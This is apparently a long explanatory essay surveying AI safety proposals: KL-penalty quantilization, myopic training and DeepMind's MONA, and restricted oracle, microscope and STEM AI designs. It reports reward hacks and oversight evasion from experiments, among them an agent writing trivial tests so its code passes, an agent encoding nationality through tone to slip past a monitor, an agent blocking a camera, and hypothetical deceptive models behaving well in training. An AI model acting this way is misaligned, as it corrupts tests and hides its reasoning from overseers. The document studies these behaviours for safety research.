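Text written by people includes fraud, malicious code and plans for sabotage. A pretrained model can produce all of these, and does so more often than once in a million attempts when the context suggests them. If an agent built on the base model deletes a log to hide a mistake 1 percent of the time, and doing so raises the score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do it 10 percent of the time.

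Better data could reduce this, but Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that it would not be enough. Even if every example came from a person who never does anything dangerous, the base distribution would be a prediction of that person, and a good predictor is uncertain in situations it hasn't seen.

Suppose a predictor gives a probability of one in 1,000 to the hypothesis that, after some unprecedented event, the person would do whatever earns the most reward. If the agent brings about such an event and then acts on that hypothesis for 10,000 steps, its total KL divergence from the predictor is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. After the first few surprising actions, the predictor gives the hypothesis a high probability, so the actions that follow add little to the penalty. The penalty grows with how strange the change of behaviour is, but hardly at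 all with how long it lasts. It can therefore stay small even if there was no chance that the real person would carry out the plan.

A quantilizer has the same weakness, because its limit is relative to the predictor. With q = 0.1, it could follow this plan 1 percent of the time.

Cohen and his co-authors fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem could matter in practice, though they thought current systems were too weak to show it fully. They propose a more cautious base, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and otherwise asks for help. If even one plausible model gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it. They present this as a theoretical alternative. Keeping track of all the plausible models would take a lot of computation, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation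 might ask for help constantly.

### Many steps, many rounds

The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, a particular sequence of actions can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. This is a concern when a disaster takes a series of unusual steps. Suppose it takes six, each of which a person would take 1 percent of the time. The person would complete the series once in a trillion attempts. If all six steps score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes each one 10 percent of the time and completes the series once in a million attempts. The compounding isn't a concern when one bad step is enough for a disaster, because the risk from each step still grows at most tenfold.

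Choosing whole plans instead of steps restores the limit of 10 but removes most of the benefit. If a task has ten decisions and a person makes each one well a tenth of the time, an agent that quantilizes step by step gets all ten right. An agent that picks from the best tenth of whole plans typically gets two or three right, because people so rarely do better than that. This loss matters because long tasks are where companies now most want to use AI agents.

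Repeated training causes a similar problem. Developers often train a model in several stages and measure each stage's KL penalty from the model produced by the previous stage. A quantilizer that samples from the best tenth of its base distribution would, if repeated this way, reach the best hundredth after two rounds and the best millionth after six. Optimisation also compounds under a KL penalty. In the earlier example, a disaster that scored 10 points above everything else happened 2 percent of the time. If developers make that policy the new base and train again, the two rounds have the same effect as one round with a 20-point lead, and the disaster happens 99.8 percent of the time.

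In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied such resets because they improve results. On a summarisation task, resetting the reference model led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. Their explanation is that a score is probably wrong when a small change in the answer changes it a lot, as when odd formatting fools a judge, and that resets tend to lead training away from regions where this happens.

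They then dropped the KL penalty and penalised steepness directly, which worked better in their experiments on human preferences and mathematics. It prevented one small model from learning to fool the language model that graded its answers. But they acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover answers that are wrong and still score well after any small change. The method also doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its base, so it lacks the part of the KL penalty that resembled quantilization.

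Others have removed the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say that it slows training and may not improve performance. They cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, as recent examples of leaving it out when a rule checks the answers. The penalty remains common in training on human preferences. The largest companies publish few details of their methods, so it is hard to say how typical these reports are. But they fit the account of an accidental adoption. Developers used the penalty because it kept outputs readable, and they have less reason to keep it when the reward no longer depends on a reward model that can mistakenly give strange text a high score.

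This matters especially for pass/fail rewards. The limit of 1/P holds for the policy that a KL penalty selects. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes earns the same reward, including one that always uses the same cheat.

### What restraint costs

A quantilizer can only rarely take actions that are very rare in its base distribution. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most general account of the resulting trade-off. It considers an agent that knows its environment well and maximises an outcome-based proxy for what the designer wants. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

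They prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy that is safe to maximise has to contain a minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × (a factor for how rare safe outcomes are)

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is most likely to be possible. If that chance is one in a billion, the designer has to specify enough safe outcomes that at least one will turn out to be possible. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the number required is prohibitive.

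That depends heavily on the numbers. With an attainability of one in a billion, a safety threshold of 0.5 and typical outcomes worth about 0.01, the formula gives 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not much data. The paper's estimate is far larger because it assumes that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes. The basic theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with the same value, but the bound can still be large.

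Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports restrained optimisation. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a mixture of policies that contain no information about the environment and are therefore useless but harmless. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some penalty strength make the agent do better than those harmless policies. A slight preference for policies that score well on the proxy is a little better than no preference, while catastrophic policies remain very unlikely. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength or how large the gain is. Its base also differs from a pretrained model, which contains a lot of information about the world and could do real damage.

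Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an agent in this way also limits its value, and they regard reducing the risk without that loss as an open problem. For example, if one researcher in a billion would think of a particular cure, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to propose it reliably, and its guarantee is then worthless. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 works about as well as a person on a very good day. That is enough for many tasks, and a company could run thousands of copies, but a competitor whose system had no such limit could offer more.

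The protection could also disappear through delegation. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build quantilization into the agents it creates. MIRI had an answer in 2015, which was that a quantilizer will rarely hand the task to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. That was a safe assumption about a human trader in 2015. But current coding agents routinely start other agents, so a base distribution drawn from their behaviour would make delegation an ordinary action, and the limit would have to cover whatever those other agents do.

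## Myopia: training on short horizons

Unlike quantilization, which limits how far a system can stray from familiar actions, myopia limits how far ahead the consequences of the system's actions count. A system that gains nothing from what happens tomorrow has no reason to collect passwords or hide its mistakes today, because doing so would help it only later. Designers therefore don't have to list the bad plans in advance. But researchers have used "myopia" for three different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

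### Three meanings

- A short reward horizon is a property of training. The developer scores each action or reply by itself, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score.
- Short-sighted goals are a property of the trained system. It doesn't care what happens after the current step, even if it can predict it.
- Indifference to reactions concerns how effects come about. The system ignores whatever its output causes by changing what people do.

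For example, suppose a bank's customers read a machine's forecasts. If the machine's goal is for its forecasts to come true, it could start a run on the bank by predicting that the bank will fail. A machine indifferent to people's reactions would forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. It could still look decades ahead, so its goals need not be short-sighted. A chatbot whose only goal is a high rating for its current reply is short-sighted, but it may still flatter the person who gives the rating.

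A short reward horizon does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Developers pretrain language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs because they learned from text by people who planned ahead.

### A hack that takes two steps

Short horizons are mainly useful against reward hacks that require preparation in an earlier step. For example, a coding assistant might write tests for a program and then write the program. The developer has no other tests, so the program's score is the share of the assistant's tests that it passes. A reviewer also gives the tests up to 0.1 points for quality, but is not very good at noticing gaps.

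| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total reward across both steps, so the assistant learns to write trivial tests at step one because they make a high score possible at step two. With a horizon of one step, training compares only the rewards at step one, which are 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so the assistant learns to write thorough tests. At step two it still learns to pass whatever tests it has, but those tests are now thorough.

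Discounting the future has this effect only if the discount is extreme. Trivial tests score higher whenever 0.08 + γ is greater than 0.09 + 0.70γ, which is true for any discount factor γ above about 0.03.

The protection depends on the small gap in the first column. If the reviewer checked only whether each test was correct, both sets might score 0.10. Training would then neither favour nor discourage trivial tests.

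### Early proposals

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An action's results affect Arthur's choice only if Hugh's rating takes them into account. Christiano accepts that such an agent is not optimal. In chess, for example, Arthur would not play the best move if Hugh could not see its point.

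Christiano realised that Arthur might still pursue goals internally, for instance by running a calculation because it helps him predict Hugh's ratings. He hoped approval could govern these internal decisions too. He also suggested making each action too small to contain an entire plan for seizing control. He worried most about whether many small approved decisions would add up to behaviour Hugh approves of as a whole.

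*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes the idea as one foundation of Christiano's research programme in the 2010s. Another was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which repeatedly trains a model to imitate what a person could do with the help of copies of the previous model. The approval-directed approach requires something like IDA if Arthur becomes more capable than Hugh, because Hugh's unaided ratings would no longer be good enough. It also requires a way to predict a person's ratings of arbitrary actions, which nobody had in 2014.

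Hubinger worried that a model might deceive its developers. In 2019 he and four co-authors described a hypothetical model that has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training so that its developers don't change that goal. A model that cared only about the current episode would have no reason to do this, so Hubinger wanted to know whether developers could check a trained network for short-sighted goals.

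Training on a short horizon selects systems that score well at each step, and a system with a long-term goal can do that too. This is another form of Shah's objection to assistance games. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept the objection, though their own method relies on a short horizon. They imagine an agent that thinks about its situation and picks a single action that commits its future selves to its goal. The training doesn't reward this, but a system that does well in other respects might do it anyway.

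Researchers could look for long-term goals in a system trained on a short horizon. They could tell the coding assistant, only in its instructions, that its developers will use the total score to decide whether to keep it, and see whether it starts writing trivial tests. If it does, it has a long-term goal that its training did not reward.

### The training rule

The main candidate for a revival comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a short reward horizon with approval in Christiano's sense. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". If rᵢ is the reward at step i and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval of the action at that step, the two methods choose the action to maximise:

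- ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. A MONA agent can therefore learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. The change to existing software is small. The program cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and then trains as usual.

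Farquhar and colleagues prove a result about incentives using a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they stop at the current step. The agent still has an incentive to make its present action look better than it is, so MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit into a single step.

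Whenever he acts, Christiano's Arthur chooses the action Hugh would rate highest, whereas MONA uses approval only during training. This makes MONA's safety claim weaker. Arthur prepares a hack only if Hugh would rate the preparation highly. A system trained with MONA was never rewarded for preparing a hack, but it could have learned to do so for some other reason.

MONA is easy to confuse with process supervision, in which developers score each step of a long solution. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2025 that some people had once used "process supervision" for exactly what MONA does, but that it now usually means scoring individual steps and still optimising the sum of the scores. In the coding table, the assistant gets a score for its tests in both cases, but the hack disappears only when later scores stop counting towards earlier actions.

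### Tests, loans and boxes

Farquhar and colleagues presented their results at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They built small environments where they knew the hack in advance, and gave both methods the same step-by-step rewards.

One is a real version of the coding example, with 649 training problems. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small language model, told to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. It wrote ten tests for each problem, and another copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness. This score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score.

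After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated consistently. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote ten identical tests, each using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The reward subtracted 0.002 per character, so this program scored 0.016 more than one that sorted the list. The MONA agent wrote a program that did sort the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

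Filan asked why the MONA agent did not also write trivial tests, since these were correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the main reason was that the reviewing model rated comprehensive tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But the team did not try a reviewer that judged correctness alone, so the experiment does not show how MONA behaves when the first step of a hack looks exactly as good as honest work.

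The second environment concerns hidden reasoning. The agent summarised a loan application, then read only the summary before accepting or rejecting the application. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

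MONA reached roughly this level. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although the monitor penalised almost nothing in either agent's summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one.

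They also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model to check whether this hack needed two coordinated steps. Early in training, the tone of the summaries influenced the untrained copy almost as much as it influenced the agent. Later, the agent developed signals that it could read better than the copy could.

The experiment is good evidence that long horizons can produce hidden signals, but only weak evidence that monitors cause them. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

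The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 4 × 4 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to stop at one. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the extra moves reduce the reward by less than 0.5, while the second box adds 1.

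To set the approval for each move, the researchers trained a separate policy to push in one box and stop, then measured how much reward it could collect after that move. Blocking the camera does not help a policy that pushes in only one box, so the agent gets no extra approval for doing it. The agent behaved as intended when trained with a horizon of one move, but blocked the camera when trained with long horizons. MONA could also remove the hack from an agent that always used it at the start of training. This suggests that MONA changes which behavior training rewards, and does not just make the hack harder to discover.

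When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often couldn't finish the task. Somewhat longer horizons still worked, and Lindner recalled a safe range of roughly 5 to 15 moves. The errors mattered less than he expected, but he accepted that random errors are fairly harmless and that a consistent bias could be worse.

A fourth environment produced no useful comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in exactly half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, and some opened at 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to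 prevent.

### The horizon is not a simple dial

Camera Dropbox makes the horizon look like a dial, with safety at one end and capability at the other. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample. An agent chooses between two paths and then collects three rewards:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

With a horizon of one step, the upper path is worth 1 and the lower path −1, so the agent takes the upper path. With two steps, the upper path is worth −9 and the lower path 9, so it takes the lower path. With three, it takes the upper path again. An agent can do well over the long run because the best first step happens to begin the best plan.

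A reward hack can begin by the same kind of luck. If blocking the camera happened to be the most convenient first move for a reason unrelated to the hack, a short-sighted agent would do it, and then only the rest of the hack would have to fit within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. They think an agent is much less likely to stumble into a hack than to find one by searching, which seems right for complicated hacks but less certain for simple ones.

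### When the overseer is also learned

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task properly, which a real developer would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which has not been peer reviewed, the independent researcher Heath (2026) replaced that policy with a learned overseer. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

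| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data the DeepMind team released. Heath repeated a simpler version of their experiment and trained only the learned-approval agents himself. His best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the agents in the top rows, and he ran most settings only once.

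This makes the zero in the last row hard to interpret. An agent that rarely pushes one box into a hole is unlikely to carry out a plan that involves blocking a camera first. Heath makes this point and adds that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hack. The design also has a problem in that one of his classifiers learned from examples of a known hack, while MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has recognised. A more informative test would train the overseer without such examples and give the agent the full million steps.

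### Approval that depends on results

Generating approval automatically, by letting the task continue and seeing how well it turns out, would take much less work but would defeat the purpose. Although the horizon would still be one step, the approval would include the later reward. Suppose the reviewer in the coding example runs the second step, sees how the program scores, and approves of the tests accordingly. Trivial tests then earn 0.08 + 1.00 and thorough tests 0.09 + 0.70, the same totals that led to the hack.

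Farquhar and colleagues found this in the loan environment. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the score for that decision as approval. The MONA agent then learned to signal nationality through tone, because tone influenced the frozen copy. It could exploit the copy's reactions without needing to cooperate with its future self.

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This is very restrictive because the overseer has to know how to finish the task. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues expect to suit most cases, the overseer estimates how useful the action will be to the agent. A prediction market might estimate this better, but traders in the loan example could notice the hidden signal and bet that the agent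 will score well, which would raise approval without anyone mentioning the signal. In the version that depends most on results, the overseer watches the whole task and calculates approval from the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In 2020 Richard Ngo, then also a safety researcher, argued that myopic training can reward long-term schemes even when the overseer only imagines the results. In the example that Filan recalls, an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it after imagining the finished book selling well, without realising that it would sell well as propaganda for AI.

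Lindner agreed that the best policy under MONA might exploit such mistakes. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the first steps of a scheme would have to look better to the overseer than ordinary good work. Filan replied with a case in which they do. A system that makes chemicals produces, by chance, one that makes people slightly woozy and content. The overseer foresees rating this chemical highly later and so rates it highly now, which pushes the system towards stronger versions. Lindner had no answer to this case, but he doubted that such cases are common.

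According to Filan, MONA fails when an overseer can predict that a plan will score well but doesn't understand how it succeeds. An overseer who couldn't predict the high score would give the plan no special approval, and one who also saw that the method was bad would reject it. Improving an overseer's forecasts could therefore make MONA less safe if its understanding of plans doesn't improve as quickly. Language models would be much cheaper overseers than people, so it is worth finding out which ability they develop first.

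### Single replies and long tasks

The commenter who told Nardo that the KL penalty was accidental quantilization also described chatbot training as accidentally myopic. When developers train a chatbot on one reply at a time, each episode ends with the reply, so the chatbot earns no reward for steering the user towards an easier next question. The commenter suspected that developers did this for convenience, because it is hard to tell which action deserves the credit in a long episode. Lindner similarly told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback is "kind of MONA already".

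For ordinary chat, this is largely right. The reward horizon is short, and a person or reward model judges how good the reply looks without waiting to see its effects. The training also resembles indifference to reactions, since it ignores how users respond. But it doesn't protect against bad behavior that is rewarded within a single reply, so a chatbot can still learn to flatter its raters.

The accident also depends on what the developer rewards, because a short episode gives a short reward horizon only if the score leaves out what happens afterwards. If a company scored each reply by whether the user came back the next day, the episode would still be one reply long, but the chatbot could learn to make people dependent on it.

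The claim is much weaker for agents. The commenter counted a coding agent's whole task as one episode, which can involve hundreds of actions before the agent replies. If the developer rewards only the final result, training credits every earlier action for that result. The agent could write trivial tests near the start and get rewarded for passing them at the end. The commenter wondered whether the claim was already out of date, and it mostly is for agents trained on long tasks.

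The same question applies to reasoning models even without tools, because they write out long chains of thought before answering. Lindner suggested that strange or hidden reasoning might be a kind of multi-step reward hack, if it helps the model reach a high reward at the end. Rewarding reasoning that looks good might only hide the problem, as in the loan environment.

Agents trained on long tasks may still be somewhat indifferent to people's reactions. When a program checks the result of a coding task, the episode may include nobody for the agent to influence. If developers instead trained agents on long conversations with simulated users, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest for assistance games, the user's reactions would help determine the reward, and an agent could learn to influence them.

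A deliberate version of myopia would divide a long task into pieces. Lindner's example is an agent that would otherwise work for a day before anyone judged the result. With MONA, it might work for an hour before an overseer judged its approach. For an agent that uses a computer, one reply to the DeepMind team's post suggests grouping perhaps a hundred clicks into each step. It also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of a step to help avoid simple mistakes. An overseer who wrongly approved opening a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page could then approve going back.

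### What the short horizon costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. This helped in the coding experiment, where the measured reward was wrong, but it is a loss when the reward is right. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged moves by how good they looked would probably not have rewarded it.

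Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the example was less damaging than it seems. Lee considered the move for a long time instead of dismissing it, and commentators began to see its point once it was played. Some of the opening moves that computers discovered are harder for people to accept, but Filan said looking about ten moves ahead is often enough, in a game that typically lasts about 200. He proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's evaluation as approval, to see how far it could surpass the amateur, and Lindner liked the idea.

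Suppose approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after each action. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is never worse than the expert's on the reward used in training. The proof assumes perfect training and accurate approval, and it doesn't establish how much better the policy will be.

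Lindner argues that the loss is acceptable because people can judge ideas better than they can produce them. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself. He therefore expects that a system trained on good researchers' approval could become much better at research than they are, though perhaps not as good as ordinary reinforcement learning with a perfect reward could make it. This is plausible for proposals that a person can follow once they are explained, but less convincing for ideas like the chess move that Hugh couldn't see the point of. Competitors could still train systems to produce such ideas.

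The loss also varies by task. If a developer has reliable tests for a program, rewarding the final result works well, and MONA sacrifices good solutions for little extra safety. If nobody can check the result reliably, the measured reward that MONA gives up matters less. MONA should therefore sacrifice the least on tasks such as open-ended research or business planning, where a good final score may only mean that the agent has fooled the evaluator. But those tasks also need the most careful approval. If an agent works for eight hours in hourly steps, the overseer must make eight judgements instead of one and consider the later consequences of each step.

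In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could still notice most reward hacks and correct the reward. They described it as preparation for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect, or for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. Lindner told Filan that the project had not produced the realistic demonstrations it had aimed for, partly because the language models of the time were hard to train on tasks with many steps. He expected such training to be much easier by the time of the interview.

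Better models would make those experiments easier, but they also make it harder to choose the length of a step. Lindner's rule is to use the longest step in which the system could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people can't reverse. A system that becomes eight times as fast can do in one hour what used to take an eight-hour day, so it can do as much between hourly checks as it once did between daily ones. To keep the protection that an hourly check used to give, the developer would have to shorten the step to seven or eight minutes and pay for eight times as many judgements. If the system also gets better at planning, even a step that short may be too long.

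## Systems restricted by design: oracle, microscope and STEM AI

Training on a short horizon changes what a system learns to do, but the system can still act. Two other proposals would remove the ability to act. Oracle AI would only answer questions, and people would study microscope AI but never run it as an agent. STEM AI would instead lack the knowledge about people that makes some actions so dangerous.

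These proposals lost ground mainly because unrestricted agents were more useful. They also have technical problems, some of which would remain even if companies were willing to accept less useful systems.

### Answers that change what they predict

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worried that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future, and asked whether it would help to let the system only answer questions. They concluded that such an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Even on an isolated computer, an oracle can influence the people who read its answers. As in the earlier example, an oracle that earns 1 point for each correct forecast could ruin a sound bank by giving an answer that starts a bank run.

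Armstrong later proposed the counterfactual oracle as a remedy. A random device erases one answer in a hundred before anybody reads it, and only erased answers can earn points. Suppose the bank survives 90 percent of the time when customers see no forecast. Forecasting survival then earns 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 points on average, and forecasting failure earns 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. The customers' reaction to a forecast can't affect the score, because the oracle earns points only for forecasts they never saw.

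This works only for a myopic oracle, one that cares only about the present question. An oracle that also cared about later questions could use the 99 answers people do read to make its future forecasts easier. The remedy also takes a lot of human work for some questions. To get a bridge design, for example, people could ask the oracle to predict what a team of engineers would draw up in a year. But each time the device erased the answer, a real team would have to spend the year on the design so that somebody could score the prediction.

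Another of Armstrong's designs lets the oracle choose only from a list that people have written. A choice among 1,000 options carries about 10 bits of information, while an answer of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 7,800. Ten bits leave the oracle little room for persuasion, but it cannot propose an option that is not already on the list.

Even an accurate answer from an oracle can cause problems. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, considers a system that looks for the best plan to reach a goal with its controller's resources. The system is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act, and a controller who follows that plan turns the oracle into an agent.

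OpenAI took a similar step for commercial reasons. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it could only write replies. Four months later, OpenAI announced plugins that let it browse the web, run code and order groceries. An oracle's owner can always connect its answers to other software, so the restriction lasts only as long as the owner wants it.

### Studying a model instead of using it

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes microscope AI. Developers train a model to predict some set of data, and use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it isn't optimising for anything. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned, and people act on that knowledge themselves. The idea comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who compared studying a network to looking through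 a telescope, which teaches the viewer something about the telescope but more about the stars.

The check in the first step may be impossible to define. Hubinger points out that a good model of the world can probably answer questions such as "What is this person's best move?", and that answering them requires some kind of optimisation. For instance, a model that predicts a chess champion's moves must be able to find good moves. Developers would have to forbid such questions or show that this kind of optimisation is harmless.

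The second step was far beyond the tools of 2020. Since then, researchers have extracted a few things that people did not already know. Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for chess ideas missing from human games. They kept the ideas that another network could learn from examples, and showed positions illustrating them to four grandmasters, who all then did better on new positions. But the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, and nobody had to put the ideas into words.

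Early in 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire presented this as a new class of biomarker. Other groups would need to confirm it in other patients, but it is the kind of result microscope AI was meant to produce, since doctors could measure fragment lengths without using the model.

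It is much easier to show that a model has learned something than to find out what it has learned. In 2018 Google researchers trained a network to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. The network was right nearly every time, but the doctors couldn't tell from its accuracy what to look for.

Both successes came from specialised models and yielded one idea at a time. To replace an agent that designs drugs, people would have to extract thousands of connected facts and skills from a model and then learn to use them, whereas asking the model for a design takes minutes. Better tools will narrow this gap, but better models also have more to extract, and it is not clear whether the tools or the models will improve faster.

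Hubinger expected microscope AI to be useless for work that needs fine motor control, or for decisions too minor to be worth paying a person to make. He thought it could compete where a few decisions matter most, as in running a company or directing AI research. That may be less true of AI research now that companies want agents to carry it out as well as direct it.

### A scientist that knows nothing about people

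Hubinger describes STEM AI as training a model on abstract technical problems while checking that it considers nothing else. The main attraction is that such a model would find it hard to deceive people, because it would never have learned how they think. He saw two weaknesses. The model might build another model that does consider the outside world. STEM AI would also be no use for alignment research, which is partly about people, so it could speed up the development of dangerous technology without helping anyone to control it.

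A model can also learn a lot about people from scientific text. Papers include authors' names, acknowledgements of funders and arguments against rivals, and reports of medical trials describe what patients chose to do. Developers could train on proofs and measurements alone, but they would lose most of the text that made language models capable.

A narrow subject is easier to remove from training data than information about people. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, and their other abilities hardly suffered. However, they could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt. Far more documents mention people than biological weapons, and any prompt a person writes reveals something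 about how people think.

STEM AI already works for some problems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is valuable even though it does not model human psychology. It earned Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a share of a Nobel prize. According to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, a DeepMind spin-out that builds on AlphaFold has 17 candidate drug molecules under development.

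But general models now produce much of the most striking science. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to help produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The communities around Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, say they have verified it. Hindustan Times suggests that AI companies invest in science mostly because it is the best way to improve their models. If so, they have little reason to build a separate science-only model, because its progress would not carry over to their main products.

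### Why agents win

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, predicted in 2016 that restricted systems would lose. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses "tool AI" for a system that only informs people and leaves every action to them. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. People mostly want something done, and advice is only a step towards it.
2. A person who has to approve and carry out every action makes the whole system slower and more expensive.
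3. A system that chooses its own actions also becomes more intelligent, because it can decide what to calculate, which data to learn from and which experiments to run.
4. Competition punishes anyone who settles for the weaker system.

The second premise gets stronger as models improve. Suppose a task takes 200 actions, and an agent needs two seconds for each. Working alone, the agent finishes in under seven minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each action, the task takes an hour and 47 minutes, or 16 times as long. If the agent becomes ten times faster, it can finish alone in 40 seconds, but with approvals the task still takes an hour and 41 minutes, about 150 times as long. The person could approve only the riskiest actions, but then someone or something has to decide which actions are risky enough.

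The third premise looked doubtful for a while, because GPT-3 learned from a fixed collection of text without taking actions and was far more capable than the agents of its day. Pretraining still supplies much of what models know, but reinforcement learning has since made them much better at mathematics and programming, as the essay predicted. A tool AI can benefit too if its developers train it by trial and error and then allow it only to answer questions. The training would still produce a capable agent, which somebody would have to keep from acting.

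The fourth premise describes a market without rules. If every developer faced the same limit on agents, none would lose customers by respecting it. The economic argument is therefore strong evidence about what companies will do without a shared limit, but weaker evidence about what they would do with one.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious current attempt at a restricted system is the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data. The other part answers questions by weighing up those theories, and has no goals of its own.

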